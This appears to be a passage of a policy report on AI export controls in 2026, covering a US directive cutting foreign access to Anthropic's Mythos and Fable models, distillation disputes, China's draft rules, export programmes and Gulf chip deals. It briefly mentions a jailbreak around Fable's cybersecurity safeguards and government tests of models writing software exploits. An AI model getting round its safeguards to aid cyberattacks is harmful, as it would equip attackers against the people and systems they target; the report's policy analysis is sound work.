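The rule's country tiers determined what a company could do with controlled weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export them to the barred countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the favoured countries could store them, in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains. For example, a French cloud company could have stored a leading American model in Kuala Lumpur, but a Malaysian company could not. Malaysians could still have used the model over the internet, because the classification did not cover hosted access.

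The threshold was based on the computation used to train a model rather than on its abilities. A developer that distils a stronger model can match some of its skills with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the resulting weights would have escaped the control. Oddly, the open-weight exemption also meant that a developer needed a licence to give its weights to one company in Poland but not to publish them for everyone, including users in China. The exemption was still hard to avoid, because a licence is meaningless for a file that anyone can download, and BIS had every reason not to raise the constitutional problems of a ban on publishing.

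When the Commerce Department first restricted particular models in June 2026, the regulations still contained 4E091, a category for advanced closed weights, but the department used a different power. BIS did not formally remove 4E091 until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

### The directive to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at hacking. The company reported that a preview version had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. By June Anthropic was offering two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

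On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

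Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment. BIS had used the same tool to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The notice meant that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model.

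Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this was an odd basis for the restriction, because the restriction covered foreigners from every country and Commerce did not say in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

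The two sides disagreed about what had prompted it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

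Outsiders can't settle that dispute because the government's evidence is not public. But restricting access by nationality is a strange response to a jailbreak. If the technique was as dangerous as Sacks said, an American criminal could have used it too, and the directive's terms did not restrict Americans' access.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply a group of trusted partners, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the directive altogether. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the reversal a major change after recurring flip-flops. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026).

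| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on frontier models |
| 12 June | Letter to Anthropic and worldwide shutdown |
| 23 June | Lawsuit against the directive |
| 26 June | Partner exemption for Anthropic; limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | End of the directive |
| 1 July | Return of Fable and Mythos |
| 8 July | Reported government approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
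| Early August | Completion of a secret pre-release framework |

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce can require an export licence only if something is exported. For users abroad, it cited "sending or taking" the model out of the United States, although the weights had not moved. For foreigners already in the country, it relied on the concept of a **deemed export**. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, that legally counts as an export to Brazil.

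The argument therefore depends on what counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review finds little support for the government in BIS's own statements. In 2016 the agency explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who types a question to Fable sees an answer but not the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

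Commerce's best reply would be that if a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, a process called distillation, then giving the rival access may in time amount to giving it the model. Anthropic would have trouble disputing this, because it has itself warned that Chinese developers do it. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do this, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. On this reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat a release either.

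In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. He distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, its outputs, and all access to it. Weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect almost nobody except Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Outputs are a possible target because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyber weapon could meet that definition. Controlling all access, even for someone requesting a recipe, is the hardest to justify. Rozenshtein thinks the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export law had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

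The theory about outputs has some merit, but it doesn't justify the directive, because Commerce named the two models and not any category of answer. It would also be hard to administer, since officials can't classify an answer before the model writes it. Just Security observes that the rules for technical data assume separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a model can write something new for an anonymous user at any moment.

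Other statutes also have gaps. The Treasury has used emergency economic powers to stop Americans providing certain cloud services to Russia, so sanctions law covers services more readily than export law does. But the statute that grants those powers also protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. Legion Legaltech argued this in its suit against the directive. Commerce lifted the directive a week later, so the court may never rule on the main question.

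The November rule on remote access makes the government's position harder to defend, because it does not treat a Chinese customer's use of rented chips as an export in itself. It would be inconsistent to treat querying a program on those chips as an export when renting them is not. Congress could remove the inconsistency by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026). The order describes participation as voluntary and says it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial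 Intelligence*, the order's cybersecurity provisions aim to expand oversight without formal licensing. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute.

The critics base their case on the subsequent release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

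*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, shares the complaint. He predicted an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed the June order. By the end of that month, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he considered the prediction correct.

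Anthropic's refusal is better evidence that developers need permission than OpenAI's limited launch, which OpenAI might have agreed to anyway. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic declined a request about a released model and received a compulsory order in reply. Other developers now know that refusing a similar request may lead to an order. On paper, this is weaker than a licence requirement because nobody has to apply, but it may be worse for companies in one respect, since a licensing statute would tell them what standard they had to meet.

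The Trump administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has gone to court to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to partners such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. A secret American rule could end that kind of work without the British government knowing why.

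The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one president holding the power alone and suggests that an administration could quietly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. The company and its critics in Washington may therefore disagree more about who writes the rules for a licensing power than about whether it should exist.

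### The dispute over distillation

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The advisory introduced no new export rule, and distillation is not itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, but an American company would struggle to enforce that term against a developer in Beijing that had bought access through a reseller.

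Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is standard, and developers everywhere use it to make versions of their own large models that are smaller and cheaper to run. But the Chinese defense doesn't address the American complaint, which is about permission and scale.

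An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts suit the people who gave them, because American controls look sounder than the results suggest if Chinese progress is mostly copied, and Chinese engineers deserve the credit if it is mostly original.

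A test of Kimi K3 is consistent with the American claim that the model relied heavily on distillation, but falls well short of proving it. In July the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI gave K3 a set of 41 tasks that involved writing working attacks on known software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Ordinary customers face those safeguards and would find it hard to collect good answers about hacking, so a model that relied heavily on distillation ought to be weak at these tasks. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had simply done less training on such tasks.

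The effect of a control depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese developers' progress. If it is the main cause, American providers could slow those developers noticeably by screening customers and sharing the names of suspicious accounts. If it is one cause among several, the same measures would delay them less and still subject every legitimate customer to checks. Chinese developers need chips and skilled staff in either case, because good answers from another model are useful only to someone who can already train a capable model on them.

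Some US officials went further and suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, though it argues that open models should face the same risk-reduction duties as closed ones. A ban would not take back the answers Chinese companies had already collected. It would mostly hurt American businesses that run those models, so it would be a sanction rather than a way to stop copying.

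### China's draft controls

Beijing proposed its own restrictions on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

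Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so nobody needs permission to share Kimi K3. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that officials may want to see some future exports before they happen. If the final list works that way, Beijing would have a light check on publication that Washington lacks.

Until a final list takes effect, companies must register in advance any exports of the technologies on the draft list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration is less restrictive than licensing, but it lets the ministry see who is sending what abroad while it decides how strict to be.

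| | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | No list entry since November 2026, but BIS can require a licence by letter | Controls on listed models, including their deployment abroad |
| Published weights | Outside the export regulations | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports |
| Use over a network | Licence requirement for two models in June 2026, since lifted | Outside the draft |
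| Distillation | Developers' contracts and an official advisory | Officials defend it as a standard technique |

The United States and China have taken nearly opposite approaches. In June, the United States restricted hosted access, where the developer keeps the model's weights and can cut off a customer at any time. China would allow hosted access but control transfers of the weights, which a developer can't reverse. China's approach is closer to the ordinary meaning of an export control, and it would let Chinese companies keep selling hosted access abroad.

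The draft could cause trouble for partners with their own data rules. Suppose a Malaysian hospital wants to use a restricted Chinese model but has to keep its patients' records in Malaysia. It needs the model on a local server, which the draft controls. The draft doesn't control access through an app that runs on servers in China, but using the app would send the records there. An open-weight model that is already public avoids both problems, so the draft may push careful foreign customers towards the models Beijing has the least influence over.

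### Once the weights are public

The directive to Anthropic suggests that export controls can work without physical chokepoints, although R Street Institute drew the opposite lesson from the affair. Anthropic controlled every user's access and shut the models down in an evening without any physical checks. It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, but a developer that checked identities as banks do could, though its users would lose considerable privacy.

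The claim is much better supported for published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control on publication, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. Sherman (2026) likewise finds in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that controls on digital goods have been far less effective than controls on physical ones.

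Chips are the obvious remaining chokepoint, since models can't run without them. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter about 20 of them can hold Kimi K3. That many would be expensive for a hobbyist, but a company or government could easily afford them, and the number is far below the roughly 760 H200s that trigger the November rule on remote access. Chip controls can limit how many customers a Chinese company serves with an open model, or how many copies it runs at once, but they can't stop a determined group from running one copy. That matters because in the British and American tests K3 broke all the way through a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts.

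The other option is to act before publication. In the United States, that means telling a developer what it may not publish, and courts are wary of such orders. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Even a lawful American system would not bind foreign developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser noted that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the directive to Anthropic and marketed it as access without borders.

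Releases like that determine whom a control delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that keeps a dangerous model private while others look for a substitute. Each group finds one at its own average rate, λ per year, so the chance that it has succeeded after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, obtain substitutes for an unpublished model at a rate of 0.95 a year, because they can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. The rate for ordinary defenders, such as small security teams, is 0.70. After two years, 85 per cent of the adversaries and 75 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model then would therefore give new capability to a larger share of the defenders than of the adversaries.

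The rates are assumed rather than measured, and Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Released weights can't be recalled, and Commey's model includes a third group, opportunistic attackers with little money or skill. They have almost no chance of finding a substitute on their own, so withholding an AI model delays them longest, and publishing it gives them nearly the whole benefit at once. A control on weights may do little to delay Chinese intelligence but still be worth having against ordinary criminals until someone else publishes an equally good model.

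## Export packages and supplier coalitions for partner countries

The United States can't recall Chinese models whose weights are already public, but it can try to supply partner countries with American technology before Chinese companies do. Each sale earns revenue and takes a customer from a Chinese supplier. The Trump administration also hopes that partners who come to rely on American chips will be less willing to help Beijing evade export controls.

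### The American AI Exports Program

Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish it. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* dates the launch to 21 October, the last day allowed. Little of the programme was in place by then, and the International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce agency that promotes exports, began by asking the public how it should run the competition.

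It opened that competition on 1 April 2026. International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invites groups of companies to offer a "full-stack" package, in which one group covers every layer of a working AI system:

1. Hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services.
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, which clean an organisation's records, feed them to a model and tag examples for training.
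3. AI models.
4. Security for those models.
5. Applications for particular work, such as health care, farming or government administration.

The data layer brings a package under the partner's data law. The call requires the lead company to describe its privacy and security measures but has no rule on where the customer's records must be stored. A health ministry could therefore insist on local storage. If an American cloud company ran the servers, though, the CLOUD Act could still let US authorities demand the records. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the offer as a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), but the stack is sovereign only in a limited sense if a foreign court can order access to the data.

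The nationality rules differ by layer. The lead company must be American, with no foreign parent. For hardware, a package gets a presumption in its favour if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including parts, assembly and related services. This test is awkward for Nvidia, because Taiwanese factories make most of its chips. The Commerce Department can still designate a package that falls short or reject one that passes.

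A model's owner must be at least 51 per cent American, with an exception for some open-weight models. A French developer's open model could qualify if an American company deployed, secured and supported it, but a Chinese one cannot. The call does not stop a customer from downloading Kimi K3, a Chinese model, onto the same servers once they are delivered.

Foreign companies can join a consortium. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its home country. For example, a Japanese cloud company could take that role in a package for Japan but not in one for Vietnam.

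Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (October 2025) reported that successful companies would get federal loans, government investment and faster licensing. The final terms are weaker. A designated package gets at least one of four benefits: introductions to foreign governments, promotion at official events, priority in export licence reviews, and priority referral to federal lenders. Those lenders still apply their own standards, and the call rules out any guarantee of a licence, a loan or a particular kind of advocacy.

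Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce had meant to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, which would have meant answers by late September. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then the administration had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for super intelligence. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

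Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued in June that the administration must treat the programme as economic statecraft, or it would only approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The first list does little to ease that worry. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. An introduction from an American diplomat may help it win a contract in another country, but it did not need a federal programme to start selling abroad. The programme would add more by backing sales that private lenders consider too risky, such as a data centre in a poorer country that is weighing a subsidised Chinese bid.

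Commerce has also relaxed the requirement to bundle all five layers, which gave the programme its strategic purpose. That requirement partly answered the objection from AI Frontiers that a country can buy American chips and run Chinese models on them. But the April call lets customers buy some layers without the others, and a second phase, opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering the full stack. This makes sales easier, since few ministries want to replace everything at once, but it also makes customers more likely to buy American chips without American models.

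### What Pax Silica members have promised

The State Department has been building a coalition of governments alongside the export programme. The coalition's founding text is the Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025, whose first seven signatories were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* describes a commitment to secure the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, software and logistics, through joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technology.

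Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India joined Pax Silica early in 2026. At a Washington summit in June, the State Department announced Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands as new signatories, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who leads the initiative, said it had 24 members, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026).

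| Date | Text | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Founding declaration | 7 at first, 24 by June 2026 |
| June 2026 | Joint statement on AI opportunity | 35 |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | 10 |

The June statement favours growth over restrictions and attracted the most support. Far fewer governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which deals with economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands is not on the list, although its lithography machines make its export controls among the most important. Helberg gathered the signatories at a "Founders Retreat", so the Dutch may not have been invited.

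These texts are political declarations and do not bind members as a trade treaty would. They include no dispute panel and no penalty for a member that ignores them. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the San Francisco text imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The text sets up five working groups, including one on technology security, where officials could compare export controls. But a Dutch or Japanese minister would still decide each licence under national law. Malaysia promised more on export controls in Article 5.2 of its trade agreement than all the Pax Silica members together.

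The initiative doesn't firmly promise its members chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it a reversal from the AI Diffusion Rule because it offers trusted partners access to the "full stack" with no licensing requirement yet. But the aim of providing access doesn't change BIS regulations, and BIS has since added a licence requirement for one of the founding members.

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put a modest $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. That would buy about 7,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at around $35,000 each. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no public record of how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

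The most concrete project is a cargo-checking system called the Silicon Highway, which would begin in Panama with up to $50 million in American aid. Software would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and other commercial records, score each shipment for risk and speed up those that qualify. This could catch smuggled chips that licensing alone would not. The system would depend on governments and shipping companies sharing sensitive trade data. Bureaucracy Times asks who could see that data and how a company could correct an error that made it lose trusted status. Applications closed in August, but the outlet had not been able to confirm a recipient by mid-November.

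### Qatar's 300,000 chips

The Gulf agreements involve far more hardware. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

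The announcement names no chip model. If all of them were H200s, their combined total processing performance would be:

300,000 × 15,800 ≈ 4.7 billion TPP

That is six times the basic three-year cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for Qatar. With B200s it would be nearly 14 times the cap, although companies that BIS had approved in advance could have installed chips without counting them toward it.

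American operators get two thirds of the allowance. Qatar gains data centres and nearby computing power, but a company under US jurisdiction will choose the customers for most of the chips. The security conditions cover physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce did not publish the detailed terms. At a minimum, the November rule on remote access should apply, so QAI could rent no more than about 330 B200s, a third of 1 per cent of its allowance, to Chinese companies before its suppliers needed a separate licence.

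The 300,000 figure is a ceiling on authorisations, and Commerce announced no deliveries. Qatar also has to build data centres for the chips. A B200 uses just under 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so the full allowance would need roughly 550 megawatts before cooling.

The UAE is further along. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had computing power there equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s. The A100 is an older chip with less than a third of the H200's processing performance. The same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42, the UAE's leading AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, and gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance.

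In July 2026 Commerce dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government and approved companies. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI. Commerce justified the change partly by the UAE's "key role" in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, but neither reason has much to do with whether chips are secure in the UAE.

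According to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), G42 must also become an American company within nine months, by about April 2027. Critics fear G42 could rent its computing power to China. The remote access rule now covers large rentals of this kind, but it relies on suppliers knowing what their customers do.

G42 is also the best evidence that leverage works. To win American chips and investment, it began removing Huawei equipment in 2023 and then sold its stakes in Chinese companies. It made those concessions before the large chip deliveries began. American officials would probably find it harder to get similar changes from a company that already had its chips.

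### What China offers

China can't match these chip deals. Huawei has struggled to meet demand at home, and its one prominent attempt to supply a Southeast Asian government went badly. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and run DeepSeek's models. The ministry withdrew the remarks within days, after the US government reacted publicly.

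Beijing's better offer is open-weight models. A hospital or bank can download one for free, adapt it to a local language and keep all its records on its own machines. No foreign government can switch it off, which became a stronger selling point after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026. Chinese cloud companies serve customers who don't want to run their own infrastructure. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, so Saudi customers can store data locally with a Chinese provider.

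China also offers partner countries a role in making AI rules. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored its United Nations resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Pax Silica offers no similar role to countries without chips, minerals or capital to contribute. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, exploits this difference, calling the American coalition an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain. Beijing's draft controls on deploying some models abroad weaken its claim to openness.

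Free models have a drawback for Beijing too, because the developer earns nothing from a download and can't withdraw the file afterward. China gains goodwill, users who are familiar with its models, and perhaps later cloud sales, but little of the leverage that Washington hopes to get from chip exports.

### How long adoption lasts

A customer who wants to leave "the American stack" faces very different costs at each layer, although supporters of export promotion often talk about dependence on the stack as a single thing.

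| Layer | What the customer must redo | Strength of the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rewrite software built on CUDA and replace the servers | Strong until the hardware is out of date |
| Cloud | Move data, rebuild applications and retrain staff | Strong |
| Hosted model | Redirect requests and retest the answers | Weak |
| Open-weight model | Replace the file and repeat any fine-tuning | Weak |
| Data pipelines and applications | Rebuild links to the organisation's records | Strong if the formats are proprietary |

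Some of the clearest evidence for lasting ties comes from cloud services. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. Some customers presumably stayed because they were content, but the regulator also blamed technical barriers and fees for moving data out. Governments can lower those barriers; EU law, for example, will ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch from January 2027.

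Models are much easier to replace. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a programmer can redirect a simple application in minutes, although checking that it still works takes longer. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, a month before Singapore became a founding member of Pax Silica.

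The UAE has combined American and Chinese technology in one product. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, was built from a Chinese Qwen model and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. The Carnegie Endowment observes that traditional US allies such as the UAE "engage with China in developing their AI capacity", and adds that American technology will have to compete with homegrown systems in countries such as India. These customers are choosing a supplier for each layer of the technology, as AI Frontiers predicted.

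Hardware ties are stronger, but a determined government can break them. In 2020 Britain ordered its telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, which was expected to cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. Few countries would accept that without a serious reason. Switching suppliers is cheaper for an AI data centre, because its owner has to buy new chips every five years or so to stay competitive and can reconsider the supplier each time.

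Dependence on one company worries customers as well. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the Gulf's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia that turmoil at the chipmaker now threatens to complicate. A Gulf government could respond by buying from AMD or by funding a local or Chinese alternative, but only buying from AMD would still suit Washington.

The central assumption therefore holds reasonably well for chips and cloud services, at least until Chinese factories can supply good substitutes in volume. But it is weak for models, where China already competes. A programme designed for lasting influence would focus mostly on cloud services and the applications that connect to a customer's own data.

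### Selling to a country that needs a licence

BIS dated its announcement of the remote access rule 15 November 2026. The rule listed Singapore as a diversion risk, although Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration that same day as a trusted partner in protecting technology. The next day, the Department of Commerce named the 33 consortia that would sell American AI to countries like Singapore.

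Suppose a Singapore telecoms company wants to own 2,000 H200s and offer AI services to local hospitals. It could join a consortium as a National Champion Enterprise, and the Commerce Secretary could find that the consortium's package advances the American national interest. The company would still need a licence for the chips from another part of the Commerce Department, because its headquarters is in Singapore, though designation might speed up the review.

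Microsoft, as an American company, could install the same 2,000 chips without that licence and rent them to the hospitals. The rule therefore hurts American cloud sales less than hardware sales, and it may even help American cloud companies by holding back their local competitors. This is hard to present to Singapore as a partnership, because its companies need permission to own the technology they can freely rent.

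For now, a customer who dislikes these terms has few other places to buy advanced chips, so the lost sales may be small. The greater harm will probably come when that customer plans its next data centre and has to guess whether the US government will change the rules again. Chinese suppliers can benefit from that doubt by offering adequate chips with a dependable delivery date, even if their chips are no better.

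Commerce could reconcile the two policies by following the UAE rule, which names local companies that can buy without a licence. It could name Singapore operators that pass a security review, and grant the approval together with the export package. But G42's approval came with a deadline for becoming American, and Singapore is unlikely to accept that condition for a company it considers a national champion.

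## Why partners comply or build alternatives

A Singapore telecoms company that can't predict Washington's next rule has good reason to look for other suppliers. Governments face a similar problem when the United States asks them to restrict their own exporters. They can comply, refuse, or spend money to become less dependent on it. Their choice depends largely on how easily each side can replace the other.

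### How much a control denies

Suppose one country supplies 60 per cent of what a rival needs and stops selling. If firms elsewhere backfill half of the missing supply, the rival goes without only 30 per cent:

60% × (1 − 0.5) = 30%

Suppose, for illustration, that a country supplying 60 per cent of a good stops selling it to a rival. If other suppliers replace half of that, the rival is short of 30 per cent of its supply. Now suppose a partner that supplies another 30 per cent joins the control. The two countries together withhold 90 per cent, and the remaining suppliers are small, so they might replace only a tenth of that, leaving the rival short of 81 per cent. The partner's decision adds 51 points to the shortage, far more than its own market share, because its firms also stop replacing the first country's goods.

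*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the long-standing idea that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how easily it could find other buyers and sellers if the relationship ended.

### When a partner agrees

A partner should align its controls when:

chance of exclusion × loss from exclusion + benefits offered > lost sales + political cost

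Exclusion means losing access to American technology, parts or customers. The political cost includes anger at home and retaliation by the rival.

For example, a partner's main toolmaker would lose $40 billion a year if Washington cut it off, and ministers put the chance of that at 30 per cent, so the expected loss is $12 billion. Washington also offers benefits worth $1 billion, which brings the total value of aligning to $13 billion. Aligning would cost $8 billion in sales and the equivalent of $3 billion in political trouble, or $11 billion in total, so the partner agrees. If ministers put the chance of being cut off at only 10 per cent, the value of aligning falls to $5 billion and they refuse. The break-even chance is 25 per cent.

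Complying also has to make the partner safer. If Washington might cut off the toolmaker even after the partner aligns, complying protects the partner only to the extent that it lowers that risk. Malaysia signed a promise to match American controls and was still included on the November 2026 licence list.

| Chance of exclusion | Expected loss avoided | Benefits | Cost of aligning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
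| 30% if it refuses, none if it aligns | $12 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | Align |
| 10% if it refuses, none if it aligns | $4 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | Refuse |
| 30% if it refuses, 15% if it aligns | $6 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | Refuse |

Washington can make up for a weak threat with a better offer, but in the second row the benefits would have to exceed $7 billion. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two arrangements that might serve as a large offer. The first is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together. The second is an agreement that would let countries import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Access to chips is a key reason to join either one.

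### Threats and the alternatives they encourage

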